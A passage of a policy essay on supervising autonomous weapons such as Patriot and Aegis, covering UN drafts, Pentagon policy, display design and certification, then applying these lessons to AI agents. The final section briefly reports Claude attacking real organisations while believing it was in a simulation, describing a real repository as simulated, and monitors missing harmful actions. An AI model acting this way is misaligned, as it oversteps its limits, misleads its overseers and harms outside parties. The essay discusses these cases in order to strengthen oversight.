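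UN negotiators have leaned towards focusing on what a weapon's users can anticipate. A group of government experts has been drafting rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, the people responsible for using the weapon should also be able to anticipate and control those effects. On this reading, using a Patriot battery in automatic mode might be lawful in empty airspace during a missile attack but unlawful beneath a route full of returning jets.

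The draft firmly prohibits certain effects but uses weaker language for the measures to avoid them. States "should" limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time. They should also test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, reduce automation bias and provide understandable interfaces. These measures address most of the failures in the shootdowns, but the draft does not specify how well an operator must be able to predict the weapon's behaviour.

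By July 2026, a later draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported this requirement. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC explains that a bus is a legitimate target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes. The restriction would remove one kind of hidden state, since a tank's status is much less likely to change without the user's knowledge.

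The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, after a week of late changes. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new draft circulated the day before. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said the agreed text requires human judgement and control, and that its safeguards depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. Austria's delegate was less satisfied, complaining that a few countries had forced "important paragraphs" out at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The July wording is therefore not a reliable guide to what governments finally accepted.

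The chair's explanation of the definition matters for older weapons. According to a United Nations transcript from the day of adoption, he said a system counts as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its designers intended it for. Patriot would seem to qualify even in semi-automatic mode, because it can also operate automatically. A rule written in advance by an Aegis captain would not exempt the ship either, if the rule describes a class of targets and leaves the computer to find them.

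Governments already read the text differently. Türkiye told the same meeting that human control does not have to mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text creates no new legal obligations. Russia later said that each state should choose its own methods of control and that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions.

In November the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had wanted to start negotiating a rulebook immediately. The treaty works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members could have blocked them.

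### The American directive and the European AI Act

The Pentagon issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Engineers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. The armed forces must train its operators. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

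Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this review human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against very fast attacks or attacks by many missiles at once. Patriot and Aegis fit that description when they defend against missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, training and interfaces.

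The directive assigns responsibility more widely than the Red Cross proposal does, so it fits the Patriot evidence better. But its requirement to show status is too weak, because a display can show every setting correctly without showing what the next command will do. The "trained operator" standard also depends on good training, and Army evaluators found in 2006 that the Army's own standard had not prepared crews for Patriot's new software.

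In 2026 the pressure on these safeguards came from the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI. Its leaders wanted to move at "wartime speed", and ARI argues that Congress should set conditions before contracts and habits make them hard to impose. ARI's main proposal is a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defensive systems that must react faster would be exempt.

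A five-second delay would prevent some accidents caused by a mistaken command, if the operator could see what was about to happen. It would do little for an operator who has no reason to doubt the target. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The exemption would probably also cover Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles, where time pressure is worst.

ARI's other proposal fits the evidence better. It would require the developer to document the system's tests, training data, suitable uses, and known failures before the Pentagon awards a contract. In 2003, Patriot's testers knew of ways the system failed, and the crews needed that information.

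Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes the same approach to civilian AI. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but it covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and some medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that supervisors can understand their capacities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

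The list describes a competent supervisor well, but awareness of automation bias is one of its weaker items. People in the flight simulation experiments knew that their automation could fail and still stopped watching it closely. Article 14 would have more effect if regulators asked for evidence that supervisors catch errors, instead of accepting a warning in the manual.

### What the Navy learned from testing new displays

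In 1990, after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It studied how officers in a ship's combat information centre identify aircraft and decide how to respond, and it covered both training and displays.

Its researchers built a prototype display that worked alongside the existing consoles. One part plotted the history of a track's altitude and speed, so an officer could see a climb or descent without remembering earlier numbers. Another part listed the evidence for and against different explanations of the track, along with the assumptions each required. A third compared what the crew had done so far with the actions it had planned for such a contact.

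In a trial that Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins described in 1996, eight teams of experienced naval officers worked through simulated coastal missions using either their usual displays alone or those displays plus the prototype. With the prototype, the teams spent significantly less time asking one another to clarify the situation. They also identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

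The trial is more relevant to weapons than most laboratory experiments because experienced officers did something close to their real job. But it was small, and the teams received a package of displays, so it cannot show how much the altitude plot contributed. More defensive actions against real threats also do not prove that a crew would spare more airliners. Showing that would have required counting wrongful and justified attacks separately.

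The fall in requests for clarification is also encouraging because operators who can read information directly from a display have fewer occasions to pass on a wrong answer. On the Vincennes, a false report that the aircraft was descending spread by voice while a small read-out showed the correct altitude.

### What the console should say before launchers return to ready

The display should show operators what their next command will do, as the loss of the F/A-18 illustrates. The command to move the launchers from standby to ready had four possible effects, depending on the engagement mode and on whether the computer had already identified a target.

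| Engagement mode | Target already identified? | What the console should say before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Yes | "READY WILL LAUNCH AT TRACK 12 NOW. To prepare without launching, select semi-automatic first." |
| Automatic | No | "No launch now. The battery will launch without approval at the next hostile missile track." |
| Semi-automatic | Yes | "No launch. A person must approve an attack on track 12." |
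| Semi-automatic | No | "No launch. A person must approve any attack." |

Only the message in the top row needs to interrupt the operator and require a response. If the console required confirmation for all four messages, crews would soon confirm by habit, and the top-row message would be useless when it mattered. The other three can appear beside the control.

The message also has to reach the person who gives the order. The tactical director gave the order by voice from the battalion centre, while the launchers belonged to the batteries. If only the battery's crew had seen a warning, they might have taken it as confirmation of what the director wanted. The battalion's screen should show the same message, and the spoken orders to prepare and to fire should have no words in common. A crew that received an ambiguous order could then reply, "Ready will launch at track 12. Do you want a launch?"

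The message would have helped if the director could not see the batteries' mode or had forgotten what "ready" would do, but not if the battalion's staff had already decided to fire. In that case, the console would have needed to display information that cast doubt on the track, such as its speed. Even the speed might have misled the staff if interference had produced a false track that moved like a missile.

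A pause before launch uses up time, so the console should also show how much time remains. Suppose a missile will hit in 60 seconds, the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, and launching takes five. The crew then has 30 seconds to check. With a timer counting down from 30, an anxious crew could see that it has time to check the target's speed. When the timer reaches zero, the console should stop requesting confirmation, because no time is left for checking. A real system would also have to allow time for a second shot.

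The manufacturer could remove the problem with a simpler design that separates preparing a launcher from authorising it to fire, so that "ready" never launches anything by itself. Designers should prefer this to a warning, which works only if someone reads it. Changing launcher controls during a war may be impossible, though, and a message or a new spoken order is much quicker to introduce.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

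Crews can learn about a system's known faults only if someone tells them. A useful notice would describe the conditions that can cause an error and a check that can reveal it. For Patriot crews in 2003, it might have read: "A friendly jet that descends towards you and does not answer IFF can appear as an anti-radiation missile. Ask air control about returning aircraft."

Manuals are updated too slowly to cover faults that come and go, such as the Gettysburg's IFF failures. Each watch team could give the next a short list of current faults, which everyone would read before taking over a station. This would cost almost nothing, but it would work only if sailors reported faults that may reflect badly on their own ship.

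Instructors can also include unannounced errors in exercises and let crews discover them. Students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues checked an automatic aid more thoroughly after they had seen it fail, and the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to face surprises in training. The failures should vary, because Patriot crews who had trained on the 2003 incidents still struggled with unfamiliar ones.

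Airports insert pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert. Doing the same on a live Patriot console would be dangerous, because a crew might fire a real missile at an imaginary target or dismiss a real incoming missile as part of the drill. A false belief that everything was simulated also contributed to Claude's attacks on real organisations. Unannounced failures should therefore be staged only on a simulator or on equipment that cannot launch.

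A test of the crew's mental model would ask them to predict what the system will do. For example, an examiner could freeze a simulated display and ask, "What will the battery do if you bring the launchers to ready?" The best questions come from pairs of situations that look alike but end differently, and the search methods that Rushby, Degani and Heymann developed can find these pairs automatically. Most training tests ask operators to carry out a procedure, which a person with a wrong mental model can often do perfectly.

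If an operator correctly answers all 20 randomly chosen questions on a test, the examiner can be 95% confident only that the operator's true error rate is below about 14%. Asking for probabilities gives the examiner more information from the same number of questions. When a launch is certain, an operator who says it has a 5% chance is seriously and confidently wrong, while one who says 50% is unsure and mainly needs a better display or a reminder to check the system's mode.

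After an update, operators should take a test on the behaviour that has changed. The original version of Directive 3000.09 required engineers to retest modified software and identify any new operating states and changes in how the system moves between them. Trainers could use those findings to write the questions. Until a crew has passed, its commander could keep the new functions in semi-automatic mode. This would be expensive for an army that updates its software every few weeks, which is a good reason to group changes together.

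Requalification would not work for a weapon that learns during a mission, because the system could change between the test and the attack. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

### Limiting weapons whose failures nobody can foresee

When nobody knows why some of a weapon's failures happen, training and displays cannot explain them to operators, but commanders can still reduce the number of situations in which a failure would kill someone.

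Suppose a weapon mislabels one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for reasons nobody understands, and fires at every aircraft it mislabels. If 4,000 friendly aircraft pass while it is in automatic mode, it has a 33% chance of shooting down at least one. If commanders allow automatic fire only during missile alerts, and 200 friendly aircraft pass during those alerts, the chance falls to 2%, even though the weapon is no more predictable to its engineers or its crew.

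The benefit of limiting when automatic fire is allowed depends on whether alerts coincide with friendly traffic. On the night the Gettysburg fired at two jets, the enemy was responding to an American air strike, so the danger from missiles was high while aircraft were returning. In such cases, limiting where automatic fire is allowed may work better. Commanders could set aside a corridor in which automatic fire is off, but this would leave a gap that an enemy might find.

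Limits on the type of target also have a weakness, because they depend on the computer classifying targets correctly. A rule that allows automatic fire only at ballistic missiles does not protect an aircraft that the computer misclassifies as one. The F/A-18 shootdown happened under roughly this rule. Commanders need limits that do not depend on the classifier, such as limits on the area, the hours or the number of missiles a battery may fire before a person has to renew its permission.

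Independent confirmation can catch an error that a limit allows through. Batteries cannot provide it if their radars suffer the same interference, as may have happened in the F/A-18 case. A satellite that detects the heat of a launch would be a better second source for confirming a ballistic missile, because radar interference does not affect it. Satellites can give false alarms, as the Soviet ones did in 1983, but these are unlikely to coincide with a false radar track. A satellite might also miss a small rocket, so the lack of a detection would not prove that a radar track was false.

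If these measures leave too much risk, the remaining option is not to use the weapon, or at least not its automatic mode. Whether to do so depends on what the weapon is defending. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile and an error rate of one in 1,000, fully automatic fire would destroy four friendly aircraft for each missile it intercepted, killing eight people if each aircraft carried two. Accepting those deaths is indefensible if the missile would have fallen in the desert, but much less clearly so if it was heading for a barracks.

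The laws of war require more than this calculation, particularly when the aircraft might be an airliner. But a commander still needs the approximate numbers to judge whether the weapon's effects are acceptable, and for a new system, perhaps nobody has measured them.

### Missile attacks that outpace people

Every measure that requires a crew to check something takes time. If six missiles arrive within a minute and the crew needs 15 seconds to check each one, it can check only four. If the battery fires only with the crew's approval, the other two get through, however well the crew understands its equipment.

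The switch to automatic fire should depend on separate evidence of an attack, such as a launch warning, as well as on whether there are more tracks than the crew can check. A fault that produces many false tracks looks like the kind of attack that automatic mode is meant for. A rule based only on the number of tracks could have been disastrous when fifteen false missile tracks appeared on Echo battery's screens.

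People can also make the decision earlier, when they are able to make it well. Before an attack, a crew can check the mode, current faults and expected friendly flights, then decide under which conditions the battery may fire by itself. Aegis crews do this when they write their doctrine statements. Such rules work only for dangers that someone has foreseen, and they must expire or come up for review when the situation changes.

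### When more information makes supervision worse

A crew under attack may have no attention left for explanations, and the apartment-price experiments showed that explanations can make people worse at correcting a machine's errors.

Designers should choose information to suit the decision the operator has to make. The warning about track 12 gives the director the consequence of four facts that the director would otherwise have to combine under pressure. An altitude trend saves the operator from comparing altitudes from memory. Neither explains the computer's reasoning. When designers add such a message, they should look for something else to remove, and test the new screen with a crew that is already busy.

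The TADMUS teams asked fewer questions when they had the extra display, which is somewhat reassuring. But the prototype came from a long study of how officers make these decisions, so an engineer who simply adds every available number to a screen should not expect the same result.

### Cummings's case for certification

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argues that the debate has put too much weight on "meaningful human control" at the moment of attack. People who have to judge a target in seconds, with poor information, often judge it badly. She would rather require "meaningful human certification" before anyone uses the weapon, with people deciding after rigorous testing whether it performs better than a human would.

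The shootdowns provide much of the support for her argument. A person probably approved the shot at the Tornado, and people decided to fire at Flight 655 and at the jets in the Gettysburg incident. These human decisions did not add the protection that the public would expect from a rule requiring them. Certification also puts responsibility on officials and engineers, who have months to find a fault, rather than on an operator who has a minute.

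Her standard is demanding. Suppose human crews wrongly attack one friendly aircraft in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon does better, testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a wrongful attack. They could not fly that many, but they could replay recorded flights through the software. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war, but many followed the same routes with the same equipment, so they would count as far fewer than 41,000 independent tests.

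A certificate is valid only for the conditions tested, and armies do not always fight in those conditions, as Patriot's use in Iraq showed. Someone has to notice when the certificate no longer applies. A commander planning a campaign has more time to do this than a console operator, but even a commander will not know about a transponder that fails in flight. Cummings is right that a last-minute veto should not be the main safeguard, and certification should come first. The veto is still worth keeping for untested conditions, as long as nobody uses it to justify accepting a worse weapon.

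### Which measures carry over to AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. A person who supervises an agent has much the same job as a Patriot operator and can face the same problems of hidden system states and mistaken beliefs. Engineers can adapt most of the weapons measures for use with agents, but they have tested few of these measures with the people who supervise them.

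| Measure | Equivalent for an AI agent | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Show the state and the effect of the next command | List live connections and permissions, and preview any action that cannot be undone | Little on whether supervisors make better decisions |
| Tell operators about known faults | Describe the kinds of task on which this version misbehaves | Developers can find such patterns; no trial shows how much supervisors gain from knowing them |
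| Train on unannounced failures | Plant realistic errors in practice runs | None comparable to the training studies with simpler aids |
| Requalify after updates | Test supervisors' predictions for each new version | Versions of Claude differed greatly in conduct, but nobody has tested requalification |
| Limit place, time and target | Restrict networks, accounts, spending and length of run | Good: Anthropic thinks isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents |
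| Independent confirmation | Use a monitor that does not rely on the agent's own account | Some: one monitor flagged far more harmful actions without the agent's reasoning, but missed others |

The limits have the best support because they do not depend on anyone predicting the agent correctly, but someone must check that they are in place. Before every run, a tester should try to reach an outside system from the test machine. In Claude's case, that check would have revealed the hidden state in seconds.

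Previews also transfer well to AI agents, up to a point. Programmers already use "dry runs", in which a command lists the files it would change without changing them. Before an agent publishes software, its supervisor could see a similar notice: "This will upload a package to a public repository. Anyone can install it." The notice should come from ordinary software that inspects the command. An agent that writes its own notice may describe a real repository as part of a simulation, as Claude did in its reasoning.

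But a preview covers only one action, and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. The console message for Patriot is reliable because engineers know every effect of moving a launcher to ready. Nobody can list what an agent will do after the next twenty results come back, and the same agent may choose differently on another run. Tests of how well supervisors can predict an agent should therefore cover rates and situations, such as whether the agent is more likely to exceed its limits when a task is impossible.

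Waiting for human approval usually does much less harm with an AI agent than with a missile battery. A company can nearly always wait ten minutes for a person to check before it publishes a package, deletes a database or pays an invoice, and the delay doesn't endanger lives. Developers therefore have less excuse for letting an agent take irreversible actions automatically. Defence against a fast cyberattack is an exception, and there designers must decide in advance what the system may do without approval, as they had to with Patriot.
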